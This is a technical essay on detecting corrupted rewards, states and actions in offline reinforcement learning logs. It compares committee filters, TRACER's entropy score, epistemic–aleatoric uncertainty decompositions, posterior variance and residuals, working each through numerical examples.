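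Classification researchers have long looked for mislabelled data by checking whether several models agree that a label is wrong. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) use a committee of classifiers to filter a dataset before the final training. They divide the data into parts and train several learning algorithms on all but one part. Each classifier then marks a held-out record as mislabelled if it predicts a different class from the recorded one. Brodley and Friedl trace the idea to a test for outliers in regression, which fits a model without the suspected point and checks whether the point is consistent with that model.

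The committee's votes can lead to two kinds of filter. A majority filter removes a record if more than half of the classifiers reject its label, and a consensus filter removes it only if they all do. Suppose there are three classifiers, each wrongly rejects a correct label 20 per cent of the time, each wrongly accepts a false label equally often, and their mistakes are independent:

| Filter | Correct records removed | Mislabelled records kept |
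|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Consensus | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when they are plentiful. On five datasets, filtering substantially improved the accuracy of the final classifier when up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' mistakes should be independent, because a majority filter is no better than a single classifier if they all err on the same records.

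For this reason, Brodley and Friedl's committee contains different learning algorithms, whereas a standard Q-ensemble contains copies of one network. Copies with different starting weights may well misjudge the same rare event. Brodley and Friedl worry about such events because a correct exception to a general rule looks just like a mislabelled record. They also warn that if one faulty process labelled all the data, the held-out parts contain the same errors as the rest, and the classifiers can learn to reproduce them. If a hospital ward entered every dose in the wrong unit, for example, adding more critics would not help.

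Unlike a class label, which is a fixed entry in the dataset, a value function's training target can be distorted by corruption elsewhere in the log. The critics' predictions may therefore appear to contradict a record that is correct.

One way around this is to train a committee to predict the immediate reward from the state and action, and compare its predictions with the recorded reward. This comparison doesn't include estimated future value, so large targets can't mask a false reward. A second committee could predict the next state, and the two together would indicate whether the recorded reward or the recorded next state is likely to be false.

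## Scoring samples by entropy

An ordinary critic gives the same estimate, 50, to an action that always returns 50 and to one that returns 0 or 100 with equal odds. A critic that learns the whole return distribution can distinguish the two, and the spread of that distribution can serve as a score for each record. TRACER (Yang et al., 2024) uses entropy to measure this spread.

### Entropy of a continuous quantity

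For a quantity with a few possible outcomes, entropy is the sum of −p log p over their probabilities. With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has log 2, or 0.69. For a continuous quantity such as a return, a probability density p(x) replaces the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

If the returns are spread evenly over an interval of width w, the density is 1/w and the entropy is log w. Widths of 1, 10 and 100 give entropies of 0, 2.3 and 4.6. A width of 0.1 gives −2.3. A continuous quantity can have negative entropy, which only means that its distribution is narrow in the chosen units.

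Entropy and variance can rank distributions differently. Suppose half of an action's returns lie between 0 and 1 and the other half between 99 and 100. Their standard deviation is 49.5, but their entropy is only 0.69 because they occupy two narrow intervals. Returns spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a smaller standard deviation, 28.9, and a much higher entropy, 4.6. A log that mixes correct rewards with reversed ones tends to produce separate clusters of returns, so it may change the entropy only slightly.

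Entropy also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 adds log 100, or 4.6, to every entropy. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold for suspicious records would no longer work. Within a single dataset, a return of 300 ± 30 also scores 4.6 higher than a return of 3 ± 0.3, though both vary by 10%. As with ensemble disagreement, comparing records with similar mean values is safer.

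### Learning a distribution through its quantiles

The quantile at level τ is the value below which a share τ of the returns falls. A critic can learn it from a loss that weights errors by their direction. At level 0.9, the loss multiplies an error by 0.9 if the target is above the prediction and by 0.1 if it is below.

Suppose a critic is learning the 0.9 quantile of targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it currently predicts 50. The targets above 50 pull the prediction up with a weight of 0.9 and those below pull it down with a weight of 0.1, so it rises. The two pulls balance at 90, where only a tenth of the targets lie above the prediction. Repeating this for many quantile levels traces out the whole distribution. In TRACER, the level is an input to the network, so one critic can return any quantile.

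The targets also have to form a distribution. Like IQL, TRACER trains a separate network for the value of the next state, but this network also outputs quantiles. Each target is the recorded reward plus a discounted quantile of the next state's value, so randomness at later steps affects the value distributions at earlier ones. The loss grows linearly rather than quadratically with large errors, which limits the effect of extreme targets.

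### TRACER's model

TRACER trains five critics on the robot tasks. For each record, it draws 32 random quantile levels between 0 and 1 and computes each critic's estimate of the return at every level. An epoch of 1,000 updates took 19.4 seconds on the Hopper task, compared with 9.2 for RIQL, partly because of these extra samples.

Unlike an ordinary critic, TRACER's critic takes the recorded reward as an input along with the state and action. A false reward can therefore change the score directly, even for a record that the critic was not trained on. (An appendix to the paper gives a formula for the critic that omits the reward, apparently carried over from a method for discrete actions.) The next state affects the critic only through the target.

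The variational part of the method treats the return distribution as a hidden quantity and the recorded state, action and reward as evidence about it. Three further networks try to reconstruct these elements:

| Reconstructed element | Inputs besides the return distribution |
|---|---|
| State | Action, reward |
| Action | State, reward, next state |
| Reward | State, action |

Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the missing element. In its basic form, the loss for a reward r is

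½ · [(r − mean)² / variance + log variance]

If the network predicts a mean of 3 with a variance of 1 and the recorded reward is −3, the loss is 18. Raising the variance to 36 lowers the loss to about 2.3, so the network can reduce its loss on a reward far from the predicted mean by predicting a larger variance. TRACER uses the same kind of loss for the state and action, again replacing the squared errors with a term that grows linearly with the error.

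For a second loss, TRACER gives the critic a reward drawn from the reward network instead of the recorded one and penalizes any change in the return distribution. It does the same with the reconstructed state and action. This should make the critic less sensitive to a recorded reward that is inconsistent with the rest of the record.

Reconstruction error may be an unreliable detector on its own because the reward network takes as input a return distribution that the critic computed from the recorded reward. The network may therefore be able to recover a false reward instead of predicting a different one. A committee that predicts the reward from the state and action alone avoids this problem.

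### What the score measures

TRACER then computes the entropy of each critic's return distribution and gives high-entropy records less weight in the variational loss. Yang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from the inherent, or aleatoric, uncertainty of returns, and say they focus on the latter. Although they present TRACER as a Bayesian method, its score therefore largely measures aleatoric uncertainty.

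Computing the entropy separately for each critic leads to the same conclusion. A single predictive distribution does not represent uncertainty about whether it is correct, so *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns it zero epistemic uncertainty and treats its entropy as aleatoric.

The five critics in the earlier example had mean estimates of 60, 95, 120, 80 and 105. If each critic predicts returns spread evenly over a range only 1 unit wide, each entropy is 0, and the record looks safe although the critics disagree widely. If all five instead predict returns spread evenly from 0 to 100, each entropy is 4.6, and the record looks suspicious even if the action's returns really vary that much.

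If the critic, which takes the reward as an input, learned the target formula exactly, it would add the reward to the discounted value of the next state. A false reward of 30 in place of 3 would then raise all 32 quantiles by 27 without changing the distances between them, which would leave the entropy unchanged. The score would rise only if the unusual reward also made the critic predict a wider distribution. This may well happen, since neural networks often give erratic outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but the loss does not require it.

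The score also includes some epistemic uncertainty, because a poorly constrained critic may learn the wrong spread. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the variance of one critic's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It proposes averaging each quantile over the possible critics, then taking the variance of these averages. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by taking the variance of each quantile across critics, then averaging these variances over the quantiles.

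Suppose one critic puts the low, middle and high quantiles at 10, 10 and 10, and another puts them at 6, 10 and 14. The averages across critics at each quantile are 8, 10 and 12, and their variance, 2.7, is the aleatoric part. The variances across critics at each quantile are 4, 0 and 4, and their mean, also 2.7, is the epistemic part. The variances within the two critics are 0 and 10.7, with a mean of 5.3. Under the law of total variance, all 5.3 would be aleatoric and none epistemic, because both critics have the same mean. TRACER's five critics already produce the quantiles needed for this calculation, provided that all five are evaluated at the same quantile levels.

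### The printed estimator

There is also a problem with the entropy formula that the TRACER paper prints. To estimate entropy from quantiles, one needs the density between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. The gap between their levels is the probability of a return falling there, and the gap between their values is the width of the interval. The density is the level gap divided by the return gap, which gives the standard estimate:

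H ≈ sum of (level gap) · log(return gap / level gap)

Yang and colleagues begin their derivation with the usual definition of entropy. In the final formula, however, they use the level gap itself as the density (after averaging it with the neighbouring gap):

printed score = −sum of (level gap) · (return gap) · log(level gap)

With 32 evenly spaced levels, every level gap is 1/32. The factor in front of each return gap is then (1/32) · log 32, or 0.108, and the return gaps add up to the range of the predicted returns. The printed score is therefore about 0.108 times that range, whereas entropy grows with the logarithm of the width:

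| Returns | Entropy | Printed score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| Half from 0 to 1, half from 99 to 100 | 0.69 | 10.8 |

Both scores rank distributions of the same shape in the same order. This may explain how Yang and colleagues could have used the printed formula and still found that corrupted data tend to score higher than clean data. For distributions of different shapes, the printed score depends only on the two outermost quantiles, which are usually the hardest to estimate. If corruption adds a few extreme returns, the printed score could rise sharply while the entropy barely changes, so the printed score might detect such corruption better.

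Random levels add noise to the printed score. A level gap of 0.1 multiplies the return gap by 0.23, but a level gap of 0.01 multiplies it by only 0.046, so the same return distribution can get different scores from different draws. Using one fixed set of levels for the whole log would prevent this.

Yang and colleagues divide the entropies by the mean of the predicted returns in each batch, which also suits the printed formula better than it suits entropy. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 multiplies both the range and the mean by 100, so the normalized printed score doesn't change. Entropy only gains 4.6, so dividing it by a mean that is 100 times larger pushes most scores towards zero. With either score, the division fails when the mean is close to zero and reverses the ranking when the mean is negative.

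These points apply to the formula as printed, and the released code may compute something else. The paper also gives the Q-value as the sum of the 32 sampled returns, where one would expect their average, so some of its formulas may contain misprints. Anyone who reuses the score should check which formula the code uses and test it on distributions of known width.

### Extracting the epistemic part

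An ensemble of return distributions contains information about epistemic uncertainty that TRACER's score leaves out. The usual way to extract it is to pool the members' distributions with equal weight and subtract:

epistemic part = entropy of the pooled distribution − average entropy of the members

As in the variance formula, the average over the members is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which is how much we would learn about the return by knowing which member is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the formula as standard for choosing which data to label, deciding when a model should abstain, and detecting unfamiliar inputs, but does not list finding corrupted training data.

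Suppose an ensemble has two members, and each predicts returns spread evenly over an interval of width 10:

| Member A | Member B | Average entropy | Pooled entropy | Epistemic part | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 to 15 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 6.25 |
| 0 to 10 | 20 to 30 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 0 to 10 | 200 to 210 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 10,000 |

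The epistemic part stops growing once the critics' distributions no longer overlap. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of ensemble members, which is 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. If the critics predict narrow distributions, many records could reach this maximum, and the score could not rank them. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies how the number of posterior samples limits the values of the two parts, and connects these limits to cases where estimated epistemic uncertainty falls although the training data are still inadequate.

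Mutual information has an advantage when the members' distributions differ in shape. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* recommends it for this reason. For the earlier pair with equal means and variances (−1 or +1 against a bell curve), mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69, because a single return would reveal which member produced it.

It also doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying the rewards by 100 adds 4.6 to both entropies, and the subtraction cancels this increase.

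For TRACER's critics, the calculation would start from 5 × 32 = 160 predicted returns per record. A simple method is to divide the range of returns into bins, use the same bins for all five critics, and compute the entropy of the share of returns in each bin. The bin width cancels in the subtraction, and the result is never negative. The bins shouldn't be too narrow, or two critics with almost identical predictions will appear not to overlap.

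The TRACER formula as printed would not work here. Suppose all five critics predict the same distribution, with a range of 100. The epistemic uncertainty should be 0, but the formula would give −7.7, because each critic scores 10.8 while the pooled set, which has 160 levels with gaps of 1/160, scores only 3.2.

### The dispute over the decomposition

Even a correctly computed subtraction may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed several properties that the two measures should have, such as epistemic uncertainty being greatest under complete ignorance. They showed that mutual information and average entropy violate some of these properties.

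Measured in bits, the entropy of a fair coin toss is 1. If a coin's probability of heads is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the coin certainly has two heads or two tails, with equal odds, the formula gives 0 bits of aleatoric and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is thus higher for the second coin, even though more is known about it. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the aleatoric part is an average over the model's current beliefs. When those beliefs are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without knowing the true probability.

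*Subjective Risk Decomposition* replies that the results depend on how one evaluates a prediction, and it questions whether complete ignorance should have the higher epistemic score. This is reasonable, because a single toss would settle whether a coin is double-headed or double-tailed but would reveal much less about a coin whose probability of heads could be anything.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead proposes separate measures for each class, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance version because it avoids these violations. The second paper also cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators become almost random when outcomes contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty. That would be a serious problem for logs of treatments or human ratings, where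 similar cases often have different outcomes.

A related effect occurs with return distributions. In the table above, two members with intervals 10 wide and offset by 5 had an epistemic part of 0.35. If the intervals are 100 wide and still offset by 5, it falls to 0.035. Discounting disagreement this way makes sense where outcomes vary naturally. But corruption can also widen the learned distributions, and could therefore lower the epistemic score.

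There is also evidence that the two parts often rank samples alike. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), Mucsányi and colleagues compared many methods in 2024 and found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between the two parts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In 2026, de Jong and colleagues replied that valid estimates must be highly correlated on complex data where noise and lack of knowledge occur together. Whether or not de Jong and colleagues are right, if similar correlations held for transitions, computing both parts would add little to a search for corrupted records.

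Training can also destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal, even when the loss correctly rewards accurate predictions, according to a theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026). This resembles the memorisation problem for ordinary critics and is another reason to score records with critics that did not train on them.

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from classification, so a better way to choose between the scores for a log of transitions is to corrupt part of a trusted log and check which score identifies the corrupted records.

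### Other approximate posteriors

The subtraction requires several samples from a posterior over critics. These can come from an ensemble or from dropout, which takes less compute because it uses a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. If it stays on during evaluation, repeated passes give different predictions, which can replace those of the ensemble members.

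The resulting spread depends heavily on how the network divides a prediction among its units. Suppose a prediction of 100 is the sum of 100 units that contribute 1 each. If dropout switches off each unit with a probability of 10 per cent and scales up the rest to compensate, the standard deviation is 3.3. If ten units contribute 10 each, it is 10.5. Neither number depends directly on how many records support the prediction, so the dropout rate needs tuning before the spread is much use for detecting missing data.

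Evidential networks avoid repeated passes by predicting a distribution over possible means and variances. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this approach in Q-learning. The entropy of the distribution over means and variances measures epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the outcome distribution they imply measures aleatoric uncertainty. The paper also examines deep kernel learning, which feeds the network's learned features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Both methods provably give higher epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but deep kernel learning does not separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Like disagreement between held-out critics, distance from the data may reveal a false state or action but not a false reward.

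A Bayesian last layer is a simpler relative of deep kernel learning. It keeps the trained network fixed up to its final layer and computes an exact posterior for the weights of that layer, as in linear regression. If n records have the same single feature, equal to 1, the variance of the predicted mean is

noise variance / (n + λ)

where λ is a constant that expresses how strongly the prior holds the weight near zero. With λ = 1, nine records give a tenth of the noise variance and 99 records give a hundredth. The recorded rewards do not appear in this formula, so a false reward can affect the variance only indirectly, by changing the learned features or the estimated noise.

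## When a corrupted sample raises the score, and when it does not

The formula for the Bayesian last layer's uncertainty does not contain the recorded rewards, so a false reward hardly changes the score. Several other uncertainty measures share this property. Bayesian linear regression has an exact solution, so it is a good model for studying why this happens and which changes would make the score respond.

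### Posterior variance without the rewards

Suppose each state-action pair has its own weight w, which is its estimated value. The discount factor is 0, so the target is simply the recorded reward. Each reward equals the true value plus bell-curve noise, whose variance σ² the model takes as known. Before seeing any data, the model gives w a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ². After n records of the pair, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

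−½ · [(n/σ² + 1/τ²) · w² − 2w · (sum of the rewards) / σ²]

This describes another bell curve. The coefficient of w² alone determines its width, and the rewards appear only in the other term, which shifts its centre:

posterior variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

posterior mean = posterior variance · (sum of the rewards) / σ²

The variance therefore depends on how many records the pair has, but not on the rewards in them. The textbook chapter *Regression* derives the general version, in which each input is a vector of features x and different inputs share weights. The variance of the predicted value is then xᵀA⁻¹x, where

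A = (sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all records) / σ² + inverse of the prior covariance

The variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings also does not depend on the targets. *Student-t Process Quadratures for Filtering of Non-Linear Systems with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2017) points out that one can know this variance before making any observations, which is an advantage in some applications. Here it is a serious limitation, because a variance computed without the rewards cannot be used to identify which of them are false.

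For example, suppose both variances are 1. A common pair has 99 records with the true reward of 1, and someone then changes ten of those rewards to −30. A rare pair has one record, with a correct reward of 1.

| Pair | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common, all rewards correct | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Common, ten rewards of −30 | −2.11 | 0.01 |
| Rare, reward correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |

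The corruption makes a good action look bad, but the common pair's variance stays at 0.01. The rare pair's variance is 50 times higher, so ranking by posterior variance puts its correct record above all ten false ones. More data from the same source would make the ranking worse. With 999 records and the same share of false rewards, the common pair's variance would fall to 0.001. *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models* (2015) warns that the variance near a point can shrink as observations accumulate there, even if their values scatter more than expected.

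Ye and colleagues use a closely related quantity in their theory. In the linear case, their uncertainty is at most the square root of xᵀΛ⁻¹x, where Λ adds up the inputs in the same way as A. They interpret 1/(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) as the effective number of samples in the direction of x. Their procedure limits the influence of records where a false reward could do the most damage. It computes the weights from only the states and actions, so in theory it doesn't detect whether a reward is false.

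### Leverage and residuals

Statisticians call this potential for damage leverage. A record has high leverage if its input is unusual for the dataset, so its label strongly affects the fit. In the example, leverage is the change in the posterior mean when the record's own reward changes by 1. It is 0.01 for each record of the common pair and 0.5 for the record of the rare pair. These values equal the posterior variances because the noise variance is 1. Changing a reward from 1 to −30 would lower the estimate by 0.31 at the common pair and by 15.5 at the rare one.

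Unlike leverage, the residual distinguishes the false rewards from the correct ones. At the corrupted common pair, the false rewards lie about 28 below the posterior mean and the correct ones about 3 above it. Ranking the records by residual size therefore puts all ten false ones first. A fixed threshold would be less reliable. The model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1, so even the correct rewards are about three standard deviations from the mean, and a rule that flags anything beyond three would flag all 99 records.

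A loss that limits the influence of extreme targets would give a better fit. The Huber loss, which RIQL uses, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the switch occurs at an error of 1, each false reward contributes a gradient of constant size 1, and the best fit is 0.88 instead of −2.11. The residuals are then 0.12 for the correct records and 30.9 for the false ones. The approximate posterior variance, which depends on the curvature of the loss, rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, because the ten false records no longer contribute to the curvature.

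A record with high leverage pulls the estimate toward its own target, so its residual can be small even when the target is false. If the rare pair's only reward were a false −30, the posterior mean would be −15 and the residual only 15. Without a prior, the residual would be zero. Dividing the residual by (1 − leverage) corrects for this by giving the distance between the record's target and the prediction of a model fitted without that record. That distance is 30 for the false rare record and 28.2 for each false record of the common pair.

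Combining the two by measuring how much the estimate moves when a record is removed gives the wrong order in the example. Removing one false record moves the common pair's estimate by only 0.28, because the other nine remain. Removing the rare pair's correct record moves its estimate by 0.5. The records that most influence the fit are not necessarily false.

### What resampling changes

Resampling makes the ensemble's spread depend on the rewards. Suppose each critic draws 99 records of the common pair with replacement and takes their average reward. With correct rewards, every critic estimates exactly 1 and the spread is zero. After the corruption, one critic might draw seven false rewards and another thirteen, so their estimates are −1.2 and −3.1. The standard deviation across many critics is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of their number:

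9.34 / √99 ≈ 0.94

This changes the ranking of the two pairs. If each critic is trained on a resample of the whole log and uses the posterior mean, the standard deviation is 0.93 for the common pair and 0.29 for the rare pair. The rare pair's value is 0.29 because about 37 per cent of the resamples omit its record, so the critics trained on them estimate 0, while the others estimate 0.5 or a little more.

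However, all 99 records of the common pair get the same score, because they share a state and action. The score shows that something is wrong with the pair, but not which ten records are false. Removing all 99 would discard 89 correct rewards, whereas the residuals can separate these from the false ones. In a continuous task, every record may have a different state, but the critics give similar estimates for similar inputs, so correct records close to a false one would still get similar scores.

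The difference between the two kinds of spread also affects the theory of Ye and colleagues, who justify using an ensemble by showing that the variance of resampled linear critics equals xᵀΛ⁻¹x. Their proof assumes noise with a variance of 1. In the example, the formula gives about 0.01, while resampling gives 0.88. An actual ensemble may therefore respond to false rewards when the theoretical score does not.

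In many ensembles, all members train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed such ensembles for wide networks and squared-error loss, where training is nearly linear in the weights. In the limit of infinite width, the labels affect the average prediction but not the variance across members, which depends only on the inputs.

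At finite width, the members also start with slightly different gradients, so training on the same labels changes their predictions by slightly different amounts. This adds a term to the variance that does depend on the labels. Multiplying all the labels by ten makes the term a hundred times larger, and doubling the width of the layers roughly halves it. Kobayashi and colleagues observed this scaling with width in ensembles of 100 linearised networks trained on small sets of images. The term may be one reason why RIQL's critics, with layers of only 256 units, disagreed more on corrupted data. But the term doesn't have to be largest at the false labels, and it is zero at a training record that every member has memorised.

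### Conditions under which the score responds

A false state or action is the easiest corruption to detect because it changes the input. If the log records a 5 mg dose as 50 mg and no other record has that dose, the corrupted record becomes a rare pair with a variance of 0.5. If the log also contains 99 correct records of 50 mg, the variance is only about 0.01. The corrupted record then acts like a false label for 50 mg, and only its residual can reveal it.

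Leverage can also reveal readings that are ordinary separately but inconsistent with each other. Suppose two standardized readings have a correlation of 0.99 across the log. In a linear model of the two, a record where both are one standard deviation above average has ordinary leverage. If noise lowers one of them to its average, the record's leverage rises 50-fold, although both readings are still common. The noise in the RIQL protocol tends to produce such inconsistencies, so input-based scores may well find its corrupted states. A false next state is not an input of its own record, but the critics can also evaluate it, and they should disagree more if it is unusual.

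If the model learns the noise variance from the data, the score depends on the reward values. The variance of the 99 corrupted rewards is 87, whereas the example assumed 1. If the model applies this estimate to the whole log, the common pair's posterior variance rises from 0.01 to 0.47, but the rare pair's also rises, from 0.5 to 0.99. If the model learns a separate noise variance for each pair and leaves the rare pair's at 1, the two scores are almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.5. The estimated noise variance separates the pairs much better, at 87 for the common pair and 1 for the rare pair, but it would be just as high for a pair whose correct rewards vary that much.

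Some models rescale the uncertainty of every prediction together. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) describes it as somewhat disappointing that a Gaussian process with a given kernel ignores the training observations when computing its variance. A Student-t process, which has heavier tails, multiplies that variance by

(ν − 2 + yᵀK⁻¹y) / (ν − 2 + N)

Here ν controls how heavy the tails are, N is the number of observations, y contains their values and K is their covariance matrix under the prior. yᵀK⁻¹y is large when the observations are more extreme than the prior predicts. In the example, with ν = 5 and noise included in K, the factor is about 84, which raises the common pair's variance from 0.01 to 0.84 and the rare pair's from 0.5 to 42. The factor could serve as a warning that something is wrong with the log, but it can't help rank records because it is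 the same for all of them.

When the critic takes the reward as an input, as in TRACER, records with the same state and action can have different scores. A linear model with no prior, whose only inputs are a constant and the reward, illustrates the effect. On the common pair's records, each of the ten false rewards has a leverage of 1/10 and each of the 89 correct ones has a leverage of 1/89. A false record therefore scores about nine times higher, but only because its reward is rarer. A correct reward that occurred in ten of 99 records, such as a bonus for finishing a task, would score equally high. TRACER uses the entropy of each critic's return distribution as its score, rather than leverage, so this calculation shows only how a reward input can help.

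Incomplete training helps less than one might expect. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) points out that, with squared-error loss, such a network's predictions at any moment are an affine transformation of its starting predictions. In other words, they are a fixed linear function of the starting predictions plus an offset. The labels affect only the offset, which is the same for every member, so stopping early does not make the spread depend on them. Suppose two members start at 90 and 110 and have covered 60 per cent of the distance to their target:

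| Target | Members' estimates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 96 and 104 | 8 |
| 130 (false) | 114 and 122 | 8 |

A corrupted sample raises the score if the ensemble members learn at different speeds, as networks of ordinary width may well do. If two members start at 100 and the false target is 130, their estimates are 112 and 124 when one has covered 40 per cent of the distance and the other 80 per cent. With the correct target of 100, both would remain at 100.

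The order of the data can have a similar effect. Suppose each critic draws the common pair's records one at a time at random, and each update moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the recorded reward. The estimates never settle, because each false reward a critic draws lowers its estimate by about 3. The standard deviation across critics is about 2.1, compared with nearly zero when the rewards are correct. This requires each critic to have its own order, because the estimates of critics trained on the same batches would rise and fall together.

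### What the hypothesis assumes about the data

Even when the score responds to corruption, ranking false records above correct ones requires further assumptions about the log.

These scores reliably separate corrupted records from clean ones only if the clean ones are not rare. Resampling handled the rare pair correctly only because its reward was small. If its correct reward were 30, the standard deviation across resampled critics would be 8.8, far above the 0.93 of the corrupted pair. The prediction of a model fitted without the pair would be off by 30, the same as for a false reward of −30. No score in this model can distinguish an accurate record of a rare success from an invented one, because the log contains nothing to compare it with. Filtering out such records could remove the best evidence of how to improve on the logged behaviour.

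The other two assumptions are that false records disagree with each other and that they are a minority. The next table shows results for different numbers of false −30 rewards among the common pair's 99 records. The spread is the standard deviation of the critics' averages under resampling, and the residuals are distances from the posterior mean.

| False rewards | Posterior variance | Spread | Residual of correct records | Residual of false records |
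|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | – |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 89 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 27.6 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.3 |

With 50 of the 99 rewards false, the spread is at its highest, but the residuals cannot separate the corrupted records from the correct ones. With 89 false, the correct records look like the corrupted ones. When all 99 are false, every critic estimates −30, and the residual of 0.3 comes only from the prior, which pulls the posterior mean slightly towards zero. The ensemble's agreement shows only that the records are consistent, as they would be if a hospital ward entered every dose in the wrong unit.

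Detection can work even when most records are false, provided their errors are random and independent. Suppose 76 of the 99 rewards are random numbers between −30 and 30 and the other 23 are correct. The random rewards tend to cancel out, so the posterior mean usually lies within 2 or 3 of the correct reward, while the false rewards are on average about 15 away from the posterior mean. Ranking the records by residual would therefore still put most of the false ones above the correct ones. False records that agree with each other, however, are a problem once they make up half of the relevant data.

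The effect of false records depends on their share of the comparable records, not of the whole log. In a log of a million records, 100 false ones are only 0.01 per cent, but they would be a majority at a state-action pair with 150 records. An adversary could arrange this, and it also happens by chance where data are sparse. If 30 per cent of records are corrupted at random, a pair with three records has a 22 per cent chance of having at least two false ones. A false majority is extremely unlikely at a pair with 99 records.

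A larger log cannot remove all the damage if the corrupted share stays constant. Ye and colleagues show that, in the linear case, no algorithm can reduce the loss from corruption below a certain multiple of the corruption per episode, even if it knows the total amount of corruption.

### How disagreement spreads through targets

So far the discount factor has been 0. When it is above 0, uncertainty about the value of the next state can also raise the scores of correct records.

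Let the corrupted common pair be the last step of an episode, with a discount factor of 0.99. Ten earlier steps lead to it along a single path, and all their records are correct and numerous. If each critic uses its own estimate of the next state, the critics agree about the rewards on the path but not about its final value. Their standard deviation k steps before the end is

0.99ᵏ · 0.94

After ten steps, about 90 per cent of the disagreement remains, a standard deviation of 0.85. The corrupted pair still ranks first in this example because every critic's deviation shrinks by the same 1 per cent per step, but slight errors in how the critics fit the path could rank correct steps above it. The disagreement takes more than a hundred steps to fall to 0.29, the score of the rare pair, so one corrupted pair can raise the scores of a long stretch of correct data.

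Branching reduces the disagreement much faster than discounting does. If only half the records at each step continue towards the corrupted pair, and the critics agree about all the other outcomes, less than 0.1 per cent of the disagreement remains after ten steps. Disagreement that spreads through targets is therefore probably a greater problem in data from simulated robots, whose movements are largely predictable, than in logs where the same action often leads to different next states.

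Ye and colleagues' method allows this kind of spread because its critics have independent targets. TRACER avoids part of it, because Yang and colleagues train all five critics on targets from one shared distribution of the next state's value. This keeps disagreement between the critics out of the targets, but the width of the shared distribution still enters them. Along a single path with fixed rewards, discounting narrows the distribution by 1 per cent per step, which lowers its entropy by 0.01. A correct record ten steps before a value with a wide distribution would have an entropy only 0.1 lower.

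Residuals spread less to earlier steps. The error in the common pair's value lowers both the targets and the estimates for those steps, so their residuals are close to zero once training has settled.

Disagreement can be made similarly local by subtracting the part that comes from the next state:

new variance = variance at this record − γ² · variance at the next state

The corrupted pair has no next state, so the subtraction leaves the full 0.88. One step earlier, both terms are about 0.86 and the result is zero. The subtraction is exact only on a single path with independent targets. With ten critics, a record's own disagreement can also correlate by chance with the disagreement from later steps, which makes small new sources of disagreement hard to measure.

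## Down-weighting or removing flagged samples

Scores rank the records, but someone still has to decide whether to remove the highest-scoring ones, reduce their weight in training, or send them to a person for inspection. Another option is to ignore the scores and train with a loss that limits the effect of every large error.

The two state-action pairs from the previous section show how much the choice matters. Both pairs have a true value of 1. The common pair has 99 records, ten of which have a false reward of −30, while the rare pair has a single, correct record.

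| Response | Estimate for the common pair | Estimate for the rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.11 | 0.5 |
| Remove the ten records with the largest residuals | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Give those ten records a tenth of the normal weight | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Remove the record with the highest posterior variance | −2.11 | 0 |
| Use the Huber loss for all records | 0.88 | 0.5 |

Removal works best here if both the score and the threshold are right. At the common pair, it's better to remove too many records than too few. Removing the 30 largest residuals would still leave 69 correct rewards and an estimate of 0.99, but removing only five of the false rewards would leave the estimate at −0.64. At the rare pair, one wrong removal would delete the log's only record of that action.

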